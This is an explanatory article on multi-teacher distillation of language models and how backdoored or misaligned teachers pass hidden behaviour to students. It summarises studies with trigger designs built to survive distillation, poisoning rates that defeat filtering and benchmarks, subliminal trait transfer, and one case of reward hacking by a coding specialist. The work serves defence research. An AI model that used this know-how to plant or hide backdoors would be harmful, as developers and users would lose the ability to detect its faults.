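# Robustness of multi-teacher distillation when one teacher is corrupted or backdoored

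## What is multi-teacher distillation, and how can one bad teacher harm it?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one, or to move a skill from one model into another. Multi-teacher distillation uses several teachers for one student. The developer must choose how to combine the teachers' signals, and that choice also determines how much harm one bad teacher can do. A bad teacher may be broken, an attacker may have tampered with it, or it may have an unwanted behavior that nobody planted.

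### Matching a teacher's probabilities

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form its next-token distribution. Training on ordinary text uses only the token that came next, while a teacher also supplies probabilities for the alternatives. If it gives token A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1, the student can learn that B was a reasonable alternative and C a poor one. Researchers call these probabilities soft targets. They work the same way for image classifiers, where the probabilities belong to classes such as "cat" or "truck". The prompts or inputs on which the student trains to match its teachers form the transfer set, which need not resemble the teachers' own training data.

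Training also needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's, and sum over the vocabulary:

Forward KL: KL(teacher || student) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / q(v)]

Reverse KL: KL(student || teacher) = Σ q(v) ln[q(v) / p(v)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions agree exactly, but forward KL penalises a student more for missing something the teacher would write, and reverse KL penalises it more for writing something the teacher would not. For example, a student with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001 has nearly dropped token C, to which the teacher above gives 0.1. In the forward KL, A adds nothing, B adds 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.299) = −0.08, and C adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.46, for a total of 0.38. The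 reverse KL is only 0.12. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the teacher gives C 0.001 and the student gives it 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.38 and the forward KL is 0.12.

An attacker who wants the student to start using a token it almost never uses should therefore prefer forward KL. When the teacher gives C a probability of 0.1 and the student gives it 0.001, the size of the gradient (the push that training applies to the student's raw score for C) is 0.099 under forward KL and about 0.005 under reverse KL. This is a calculation for one token, not a measurement on trained models, but the twentyfold gap suggests that reverse KL is slower to teach the student new behaviour.

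### Who writes the training text

In off-policy distillation the teacher writes the training text, while in on-policy distillation (OPD) the student writes it and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which compares the two experimentally, treats this as the only difference between them. Off-policy training can use the teacher's text alone or the teacher's full probability distribution for each token, which *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) calls soft knowledge distillation. Either way, the student never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text does not contain them. This problem is called exposure bias, and it is the main reason for moving to OPD.

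In the simplest version of OPD, the reward for each token the student writes is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is ln 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely.

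The size of the reward matters surprisingly little. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced it with +1 or −1, depending on whether the teacher gave the token a higher or lower probability than the student did. A four-billion-parameter student then averaged 65.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 64.1 with the full reward. When they kept only the tokens to which the teacher gave a much higher probability than the student did, under 1.5% of the total, the average was 64.5. Those experiments used a single, uncorrupted teacher. If the result carries over to a corrupted one, that teacher would not need to differ from the student on many tokens to steer it.

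This simplest version scores only the tokens that the student writes. For steadier training, some developers compare the two models over the teacher's few dozen most likely tokens or over the whole vocabulary, which lets a teacher promote tokens that the student did not choose. OPD usually uses reverse KL and off-policy distillation usually uses forward KL, but the KL direction can be chosen separately from the source of the text. For example, *Micius-Flash* (2026) trained an engineering model with four specialised teachers by applying forward KL to text that the student had written.

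### Why developers use several teachers

One reason to use several teachers is compression. An ensemble, a group of models whose predictions a developer averages, is usually more accurate than any one member but takes much more computation to run. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean showed that a single student could keep much of an ensemble's accuracy.

Federated distillation instead uses multiple teachers to protect privacy. Participants such as hospitals or phone owners keep their data to themselves, train their own models, and share only those models' predictions on a common set of inputs. A server combines the predictions into targets for a student. Anyone who joins controls a teacher, and the server may never see the teacher itself.

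In 2026, the main reason to distill a language model from several teachers is to combine specialists. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it very good at mathematics or at repairing software, but training for one skill often weakens another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) avoids this by training a separate specialist for each skill and distilling them all into one student. The LLM-Core team at the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the method in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 309-billion-parameter model. The team first fine-tuned a general model on worked examples, then trained specialists for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety alignment. In the last stage, the student answered prompts from all these fields, and the specialist for each prompt's field scored the answer token by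 token. The student's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above its teacher's 93.9. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, it rose from 67.8 to 73.4, just below its teacher's 74.2.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the method with other methods on a smaller model with three specialists. On a scale where 0 is the starting student's performance and 1 is the specialists', MOPD reached 0.94. Reinforcement learning on all three fields at once reached 0.88, and averaging the specialists' weights reached 0.33. Each specialist began as a copy of the same model as the student, which the team found essential for stable training.

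The method spread quickly during 2026:

- The team behind *GLM-5* (2026) used the final checkpoints of earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had eroded.
- DeepSeek's developers distilled more than ten specialists into one student, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), comparing probabilities over the full vocabulary.
- NVIDIA also used more than ten for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), in two rounds. Some second-round teachers started as copies of the first-round student, so a flaw that the student picked up in round one could reach the next set of teachers.
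- Xiaomi kept a revised version for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and added teachers for work that is hard to check automatically, such as scientific research and long game-development projects.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 among the models that select teachers by field. Smaller projects use the method too. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling five specialists, each with 4 billion parameters, into a document-reading student with 0.8 billion. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (Nguyen, Phan and colleagues, 2026) provides an open recipe for models that reason about images and video.

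Nearly all of these systems send each prompt to one teacher. DeepSeek-V4's description is ambiguous. Its formula is a fixed-weight sum of the reverse KL to every teacher, which looks like averaging, but the surrounding text describes the student learning from whichever expert suits the task. The distinction matters for safety because if a corrupted specialist is the only teacher scoring the mathematics prompts, no clean teacher provides a competing signal on them.

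### Three kinds of bad teacher

An outsider can influence a specialist's training in several ways, even when a company trains the specialist in-house. For example, NVIDIA's teacher for office work learned from tasks supplied by the data company AfterQuery and from example solutions written by another strong model. Ma and colleagues see it as an advantage that separate teams can build the specialists in parallel, each with its own data and rewards. But this probably also means that few people outside a team look closely at how its teacher was trained.

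The crudest case is a teacher that is wrong on every input. This can happen because an attacker controls all its outputs or because of a plain fault, such as loading the wrong checkpoint. The developer sees poor benchmark results, if anyone tests the teacher, and often unstable training. Ma and colleagues produced something close to this without an attacker when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger model that was better at mathematics but wrote differently. At the start, the student's divergence from the new teacher was 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the old one. With the simple per-token reward, the student scored 45.6 on AIME 2025, down from 51.5 with the original teacher. With a comparison over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed around step 18 and the score was 0.9, down from 51.8. The software score held up and instruction following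 lost three or four points, so most of the damage was in mathematics, the field the new teacher supervised.

A collapse like that would be obvious, but a milder fault could easily go unnoticed. In a run that its developers counted as a success, MiMo-V2-Flash lost 3.9 points on a creative-writing benchmark during distillation and finished 6.3 points below its teacher on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp. A bad teacher that lowered the student's score by four points in one field would look much the same. Some fields have no good benchmark, and Xiaomi added teachers in those fields for MiMo-V2.6.

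A backdoored teacher is harder to catch. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. By poisoning the teacher's training data or editing its weights, an attacker can control what the teacher does on triggered inputs and leave its other behaviour unchanged, so the developer sees a normal, possibly excellent, specialist. For example, the safety teacher in Nemotron 3 Ultra shows the student how to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. A backdoored version could ignore all of them except those containing one odd phrase.

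Ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor because test prompts do not contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible triggers of just two tokens. Researchers who plant backdoors know the trigger, so they can report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which a model shows the attacker's target behaviour. If 850 of 1,000 triggered prompts produce it, the ASR is 85%. This figure means little without the rate for a clean model, which may sometimes show the behaviour by chance. How much of a teacher's ASR carries over to the student depends partly on trigger exposure, the fraction of the transfer set that contains the trigger.

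A misaligned teacher has unwanted tendencies that appear without any trigger. It might flatter users, cut corners or slip weaknesses into code. An attacker may have trained these in, but reinforcement learning can also produce them by accident. NVIDIA's engineers had to guard against this when they trained their software specialist. They rewarded it for passing hidden tests, and a model can earn that reward by finding the official solution instead of writing one. So they permanently deleted the later history of each code repository and blocked commands that could fetch it from the internet.

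If they had left those routes open, cheating would have raised the teacher's scores and made it look like a better specialist to the developer. Benchmarks mostly count right answers and reveal little about how a model got them. Developers also tend to test a specialist on its specialty, and few would think to check a mathematics teacher for flattery. In principle, this teacher is easier to expose than a backdoored one because ordinary prompts can reveal the behaviour, but someone still has to look for it.

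### Measuring one teacher's influence

ASR describes a finished student. It is also useful to know, before any training, how far a hostile teacher can shift what the student trains on. Sway measures this: it is how far one teacher moves the training target from what the honest teachers alone would give. The unit is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

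Sway = ½ Σ |target(v) − honest target(v)|

For example, in a pool of five teachers, four honest ones each give tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attacker who wants the student to output C controls the fifth. If the combined target is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the sway is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. If the target puts all its probability on C, the sway is 0.9, the maximum possible here.

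The same sway can produce different ASRs, depending on how the student chooses tokens. With a sway of 0.1 in this example, A is still the most likely token. A student that matched the target would never write C if it always chose the most likely token, but would write C twice as often as before if it sampled from its probabilities. A backdoored teacher may have no sway on clean prompts and a great deal on triggered ones, so a low average sway over the transfer set is weak evidence that the student is safe. The breakdown point, a related idea from statistics, is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from its uncorrupted value.

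A hostile teacher's influence depends on the rule for combining teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash routes each prompt to one teacher by field, so it doesn't combine teachers on a given prompt. *Better Supervision Is Nearby* (2026) lists one method that mixes the distributions of two teachers and another that reweights its specialists at every point in the student's text. Three combination rules cover most of the possibilities. Averaging trains the student on a mean of the teachers' distributions, usually with fixed weights. Confidence weighting gives more weight to teachers whose predictions are sharper or otherwise look more reliable. Max-divergence selection trains each token on the one teacher whose distribution is farthest from the student's, assuming that this teacher has the most to add.

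## How readily does a backdoor pass from a single teacher to its student?

When a student has only one teacher, or only one that scores a given prompt, as in MiMo-V2-Flash, that teacher's probabilities are the whole training target. Published results differ on how readily a backdoor passes to the student in this case, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether the transfer set contains the trigger or something related to it. In 2025, most known language-model backdoors disappeared when researchers distilled the teacher into a clean student. In autumn 2026, two teams found that a few dozen prompts containing the trigger, and in one case only ten, were enough to pass on a backdoor.

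### On-policy distillation with a few triggered prompts

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular uncommon word and to refuse them otherwise. Each teacher had an ASR of at least 85% and showed the behaviour on at most 10% of prompts without the trigger. The students were ordinary safety-trained models. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters (3B) taught another 3B model and a 1B model, Qwen2.5 7B taught a 1.5B model, and Qwen3 32B taught an 8B model. The students wrote all the responses to about 10,000 prompts and the teachers supplied probabilities over the full vocabulary, so no student trained on a harmful answer from an outside source.

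When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the students' ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, it passed 60% in several pairs and reached as high as 89.2%. Other behaviours also transferred at 2%. Students mislabelled more than 90% of triggered inputs in a sentiment-classification task and switched to pirate English on 69–77% of triggered questions.

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied distillation intended to make the student safer. Their two teachers, built from Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, refused nearly all harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 88% and 94% of them when the trigger was added to the end. The transfer set had 1,000 clean prompts plus 10 to 100 triggered ones, and the students went through it eight times. Increasing the number of triggered prompts from 10 (a 1% poisoning rate) to 30 raised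 the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.4% to 66.1% for a 3B student of the 3B teacher, and from 1.4% to 49.7% for a 7B student of the 7B teacher.

Meanwhile, a developer who ran a standard safety benchmark would have counted both distillation runs as successes. Before distillation, the 3B student gave harmful answers to 33.0% of harmful prompts without the trigger. After distillation at the 3% poisoning rate, that fell to 3.5%. The 7B student's rate fell from 16.5% to 0.1%.

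These ASRs are probably a better measure of lost refusals than of practical danger. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled which responses were harmful, and some of the published examples are close to gibberish. When asked to help sell stolen goods, one student treats the trigger as an acronym, invents a meaning for it and follows the invented steps. Fu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a judge model counted a response only if it gave substantial help with the harmful request.

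### How the signal reaches the student

One possible explanation is that the student occasionally complies with a triggered request by chance, the backdoored teacher scores that response highly, and training reinforces it. Fu and colleagues tested this by deleting harmful student responses before the teacher could score them. The attack success rate still rose with trigger exposure, much as it had before. A developer therefore can't rely on filtering the student's responses to block the backdoor.

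The backdoor can also pass to the student when the student refuses. Suppose the student begins its answer to a triggered prompt with "I'm sorry". The backdoored teacher gives that opening a low probability and a compliant opening a high one. Because the loss covers the full vocabulary, training makes the student less likely to refuse and more likely to comply, even though it never wrote the compliant opening.

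Two further experiments tested whether the teacher's reaction to the trigger was the cause. Fu and colleagues paired each triggered prompt with a clean one of the same meaning and took the teacher's log-probabilities for both. They split each pair of log-probabilities into an average, which the two prompts share, and a difference.

- In the Removed condition, the student trained on the average for both prompts, so the trigger no longer changed the target. The gap between the student's behaviour on triggered and clean prompts fell almost to zero.
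- In the Misdirected condition, the differences kept their size, but the team swapped the clean and triggered targets in half of the pairs. The gap shrank again, and in some settings it reversed.

The Removed result is nearly guaranteed by the setup, since targets that ignore the trigger don't train the student to react to it. But it does rule out the possibility that the unusual words, or distillation in general, had damaged the student's safety training. The Misdirected result shows that large differences are not enough to pass on the backdoor if they point in inconsistent directions.

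Fu and colleagues also worked out how hard the trigger pushes on each token. Write q₁(v) for the teacher's probability of token v with the trigger and q₀(v) for its probability without it, and let p(v) be the student's. The teacher's change of support for the token is δ(v) = ln[q₁(v) / q₀(v)]. Under reverse KL, the trigger adds this much to the push on the student's raw score for v:

Extra push = p(v) × [δ(v) − Σ p(u) δ(u)]

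The leading factor p(v) makes the backdoor transfer slowly at first. Suppose a teacher opens with a refusal 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and the trigger reverses these figures. If the student gives compliance a probability of 0.01, the extra push towards compliance is 0.04. When that probability reaches 0.2, the push is 0.70, about sixteen times as strong. This calculation uses only two tokens, but it fits the curves that Luo and colleagues measured, in which ASR often stays near zero for several epochs (passes through the transfer set) and then climbs steeply.

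Luo and colleagues looked for signs of learning before ASR rose. They checked how often the student's top choice of token matched the teacher's at ten early positions in triggered responses. In the 3B pair with ten triggered prompts, agreement rose slowly for eight epochs while ASR barely changed, and then both rose quickly. This doesn't establish that agreement causes the jump, because both measures reflect the student's imitation of the teacher. But because agreement can rise while ASR stays low, a low ASR halfway through training is poor evidence that the student will stay clean.

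### When the trigger never appears in the transfer set

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models, representing the main published attacks, each into a clean 7B Llama 2 model. The students trained on their teachers' probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with no triggers deliberately added. No student gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered requests. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with ASRs between 10.3% and 36.7%. The sixth is better evidence because its ASR was 93.3% and its student's was 2.0%. The trigger tokens were rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions, so the student had almost no chance to see how the teacher reacted to them.

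The team then built a backdoor called T-MTB that was meant to survive distillation. Its trigger combines several words that are each common in the data a developer is likely to use but rarely appear together, so the teacher's text looks normal. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the bad behaviour, and the student learns from these small shifts. When the team removed every Alpaca prompt that contained a trigger word and then gradually put them back, transfer grew stronger. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the words.

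With Llama 3 models, the student's ASR for harmful answers reached 59.9%, but only when the attacker had planned for three datasets and the developer used one of them. When the attacker planned for Alpaca alone, the ASR on Alpaca was 23.9%. In other model families, some of the apparent success was a general loss of safety, which a developer would notice. A Qwen2.5 student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, and a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher had about 21% either way. A backdoor that made the model answer in French transferred with less effect on prompts without the trigger. In the same three pairings, students answered in French on 49.7–68.6% of triggered prompts and at most 3.3% of others.

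Only a student trained on the teacher's probabilities is exposed to the small shifts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained only on a teacher's text with students that also matched its probabilities on the same text. The Qwen3 and Gemma teachers refused almost every triggered prompt, and none of the students were trained on backdoor examples. The text-only students refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% for models without distillation. Students that also matched probabilities refused 20.5% on average, and one Gemma student reached 85.5% with a trigger modelled on T-MTB. Most of these figures come from a single training run each.

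Text alone can pass on other effects of a teacher's training. The same team trained teachers on benchmark questions and had them write sequences of numbers. Students trained on those sequences then did better on the benchmarks, though the evidence is uneven. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one student gained 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 when the teacher had not trained on the questions, a difference of three questions out of 198. On the easier ARC-Challenge the difference was 8.9 points, which is more convincing. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's output on almost every input, while a backdoor barely changes it until the trigger appears.

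### Image triggers that fool clean models

Since 2021, studies of image classifiers have reported high attack success rates (ASRs) after distillation on clean images. Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that some of these attacks succeeded without a backdoor passing from teacher to student. Certain faint patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, make a normal classifier misclassify almost any image. If an attacker uses such a pattern as the trigger, the student will misclassify triggered images even if its teacher has no backdoor.

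To test this, Wang and Zhao rebuilt ADBA, an early attack of this type, and added its trigger to images given to clean classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger alone made the classifiers assign 85–97% of images to the attacker's chosen class. As Wang and Zhao weakened the trigger in steps until it no longer fooled a clean model, the attack success rate (ASR) on students that learned from the backdoored teacher's probabilities fell from 91.6% to 6.7%. A newer attack called SCAR showed the same pattern.

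Wang and Zhao's evidence against the triggers is stronger than their evidence against the original attacks. ADBA's code was not public, so they wrote their own version, and their version of SCAR left out the simulated distillation that its designers had used to prepare the teacher. Still, their control takes little effort to run, and an ASR for a distilled image classifier is hard to interpret without it. On a harder dataset with 50 ImageNet classes, the ADBA trigger barely affected clean models, but the attack cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which any developer would notice.

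Image backdoors can transfer without this shortcut. Wang and Zhao made a trigger that caused clean models to assign fewer than 6% of images to the target class, then fine-tuned teachers to respond to it. The students had different architectures from the teachers and trained only on clean images, yet attack success rates on them ranged from 61% to nearly 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 99% on the ImageNet subset.

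Whether the student inherited the backdoor depended strongly on how the teacher had acquired it. Two CIFAR-10 teachers both had ASRs of almost 100%, but the student's ASR was 3.6% after fast fine-tuning of the teacher and 97.4% after slow fine-tuning. A teacher's ASR is therefore a poor predictor of its student's. Wang and Zhao suppose that slow fine-tuning spreads traces of the backdoor into the teacher's output on ordinary images, where a student can learn them. If they are right, this works much like the single trigger words in T-MTB.

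### Whether the student learns the same backdoor

A high ASR also doesn't show that the student has learned the teacher's trigger, because the student might react to any strange string. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with a two-letter trigger that makes the model refuse harmless requests in a fixed sentence. They distilled teachers from three model families into smaller students, using the teachers' responses and probabilities. The trigger appeared in 150 of the 3,000 prompts. They then tried the trigger and six other two-letter strings, and defined selectivity as the refusal rate on the trigger minus the average rate on the other strings.

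When the trigger was always at the end of the prompt, students in all three families refused 95–97% of prompts containing it. Some were more selective than their teachers. The Llama teachers also refused 71% of prompts with a wrong string, while their students refused only 6% of these. When the trigger was at random places in the prompt, all nine students were less selective than their teachers. The Qwen students refused 16% of prompts with the trigger and 19% with other strings, so the backdoor had not transferred to them. The Gemma students refused 79% and 26%, so it had transferred to them.

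The trigger's position also mattered in testing. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts still reacted to it in the middle in 44–89% of cases, depending on the training run, but their students did so in only 10–14%. An auditor who knew the trigger but put it in the wrong place would conclude that the student was nearly clean.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers, and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. For the end-of-prompt trigger, the Llama students were almost as selective without a teacher (0.89) as with one (0.91), and the Gemma students came close too. Only the smallest student, Qwen's 0.5B model, needed the teacher, scoring 0.01 without it and 0.51 with it. So in some off-policy experiments, the student may be learning from the poisoned examples, with little contribution from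 the teacher that wrote them. This doesn't apply to the on-policy experiments, where the triggered prompts came without answers and the teacher's scores were the only source of the bad behaviour.

With no triggered prompts in the transfer set, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. That seems to conflict with Mansurov and colleagues, who found that a Gemma student refused 41–46% of prompts containing rare triggers it had never seen in training. The conflict may be partly due to how the studies measured refusals. Sumit and colleagues counted only refusals that began with the exact target sentence, while Mansurov and colleagues used a judge model that accepted any explicit refusal. When scored by exact wording, every student in the second study got zero. Some of those students refused by complaining that the trigger looked like a typo or was not valid code. Without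 control strings, we cannot tell whether they had learned the backdoor or a broader habit of refusing prompts that contain something odd.

### What transfer depends on

**Exposure.** Every language-model experiment that varied exposure to the trigger or its parts found that more exposure helped the backdoor transfer, often with a sharp threshold. For Qwen, Sumit and colleagues found the threshold between 60 and 150 triggered prompts out of 3,000. They varied the number and percentage of triggered prompts together, so it is unclear which one matters. They cite work by Alexandra Souly and colleagues on data poisoning in general, which found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that holds for distillation, a developer gains little by diluting 50 triggered prompts in a transfer set of a million.

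The attacker also has to get the trigger into the transfer set. Fu and colleagues assume that a teacher's publisher may supply prompts along with it, or that a trigger made of ordinary words will appear in public data on its own. If a developer trains a specialist teacher in-house and reuses its training prompts for distillation, one poisoned dataset could both backdoor the teacher and put the trigger in the transfer set.

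**Training length.** Training for more epochs can make up for having few triggered prompts. With ten such prompts, Luo and colleagues' 3B student had an ASR near zero after eight epochs and about 67% after sixteen. Their 7B student reached 27%, with nearly all of the increase in the last two epochs. The total number of exposures isn't comparable across set-ups. Fu and colleagues got at least 31.7% from about 50 triggered prompts that each student saw once, while Luo and colleagues got 2.4% from ten prompts seen eight times. The two set-ups used different triggers, teachers and losses. Fu and colleagues' loss covered the full vocabulary, while Luo and colleagues' covered only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so it didn't directly reinforce a compliant opening outside those 16.

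**Objective.** Fu and colleagues compared four ways of distilling the same Llama 3B teacher into the same 3B student, with 2% exposure and equal amounts of training. The figures after ± are the spreads they report.

| Method | Who writes the text | ASR with trigger | Harmful answers without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | Teacher | 56.7 ± 10.4% | 6.7 ± 2.9% |
| Forward KL | Teacher | 61.7 ± 7.6% | 8.3 ± 2.9% |
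| Reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3 ± 2.9% | 16.7 ± 12.6% |
| Reverse KL (OPD) | Student | 89.2 ± 8.8% | 15.8 ± 13.8% |

Forward KL's advantage over reverse KL was eight points, about the size of the spread, although the twentyfold gap between their single-token gradients would suggest a large one. Letting the student write the text made a much larger difference, 36 points with the same KL direction, possibly because only on-policy text contains the student's own refusals, which lets the teacher lower their probability directly. The comparison covers one pair of models and one behaviour, and nobody has yet repeated it with larger models.

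The text-only row also helps explain why Mansurov and colleagues, whose transfer set contained no triggered prompts, saw so little transfer through text. When triggered prompts are present, the teacher writes out the bad answers in full, and the student can copy them. A developer who reads the data can also find these answers, which is harder in OPD because the teacher contributes only numbers.

In OPD, the number of tokens the teacher scores affects how readily the backdoor passes to the student. Luo and colleagues compared scoring the student's 16 most likely tokens with scoring only the token the student wrote. In one pair at 5% poisoning, ASR after 12 epochs was 91.3% with 16 tokens and 18.6% with one. After 16 epochs it was 96.1% and 80.4%. Scoring a single token delayed the backdoor by about four epochs, and they built their proposed defence on that delay.

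**Kinship.** A student that starts from the same model as its teacher needs less exposure. Luo and colleagues measured these ASRs after eight epochs, at five poisoning rates:

| Teacher → student (Qwen2.5) | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| 7B → 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 98.4% |
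| 7B → 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 9.9% | 52.3% |
| 7B → 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 83.7% |

At 3% poisoning, only students that were the same model as their teacher had the backdoor. At 10%, every student had it, and the 1.5B student of the 3B teacher had a higher ASR than its teacher (98.4% against 87.8%). Being the same model as the teacher therefore seems to lower the poisoning rate needed for transfer without limiting how strong the transfer can become at higher rates. The French-language backdoor also passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another company. Mansurov and colleagues found more transfer to students of the teacher's size than to smaller ones (85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma, and 69.0% against 19.0% for Qwen3). None of these comparisons separates the effect of shared origin from that of equal size.

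In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialist teachers usually start as copies of the same model as the student, which favours backdoor transfer. An attacker who compromises one teacher therefore doesn't need to arrange for a closely related student. The largest teacher in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as MiMo-V2-Flash, and it is unknown how much exposure a backdoor would need to transfer at that larger scale.

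## Can a teacher pass on bad behaviour without a trigger?

A teacher can pass on an unwanted tendency without a trigger, even through training text unrelated to it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. It works best when the teacher and student start from the same model, as they usually do in multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

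*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which a teacher receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any output that mentions the trait, fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without the instruction, and ask the student for its favourite animal. When the teacher was told to love owls, students named owls over 60% of the time, compared with about 12% for the original model, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5 7B. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned after training on its numbers, code or worked solutions.

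A content filter probably could not catch this. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) kept only replies that consisted of exactly ten two-digit numbers, and the student still picked up preferences for colours, cities and animals. But it often picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. A teacher with a preference for vermilion multiplied its student's odds of answering "red" by many thousands and barely changed its odds of answering "vermilion". If misalignment behaves like colour preferences, an auditor who tests the student only for the teacher's known flaw could miss a related one.

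A favourite colour is very different from misconduct, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they studied were simple, as Nature Asia notes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested harder cases. Its teacher learned an arbitrary mapping from 50,000 examples, and a student acquired some of that ability from unrelated, filtered data. The paper also found that backdoors transferred from teacher to student.

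### The theorem, and why it needs a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. If the teacher takes one small training step on its own objective, and the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's step does not move it away from the teacher's objective.

The proof is short. Let a be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the table of how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes. For tiny changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Ja. Gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size η, then gives:

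Student's step = η JᵀJa

Overlap with the teacher's change = aᵀ(η JᵀJa) = η‖Ja‖² ≥ 0

The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The teacher changed by gradient descent on its own objective, so the student's step also lowers that objective or leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning works when the student matches probabilities with KL divergence.

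For example, take a model with two weights, and suppose the teacher's training changed them by +0.3 and −0.1. On the student's training input, the output rises by one unit for each unit of either weight, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. The student closes this gap by raising both weights by 0.1. Its second weight rises while the teacher's fell, but the overlap is still positive, at 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the output rose by three units for each unit of the second weight, the teacher's two changes would cancel out on that input, and the student would learn nothing from it.

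The argument fails when the models start from different weights. Most of the gap between their outputs then reflects the different starting points, and closing it need not move the student in the direction of the teacher's training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation: a student can pick up a preference from unusual number patterns only if its weights link the two in the same way as the teacher's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues reporting that transfer between different models is still possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. The theorem doesn't explain that result. Perhaps text on many subjects carries some of the trait in its meaning, which any model can learn from.

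### What the theorem leaves out

Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only one. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens after the first step, using a small classifier of handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

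On 78% of steps, the student's updates overlapped slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%. The student still matched the spare outputs just as well, so a developer could not have told from the distillation loss whether it had acquired the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, extend the mathematics to many steps and find that a helpful component persists, although the strict guarantee no longer holds.

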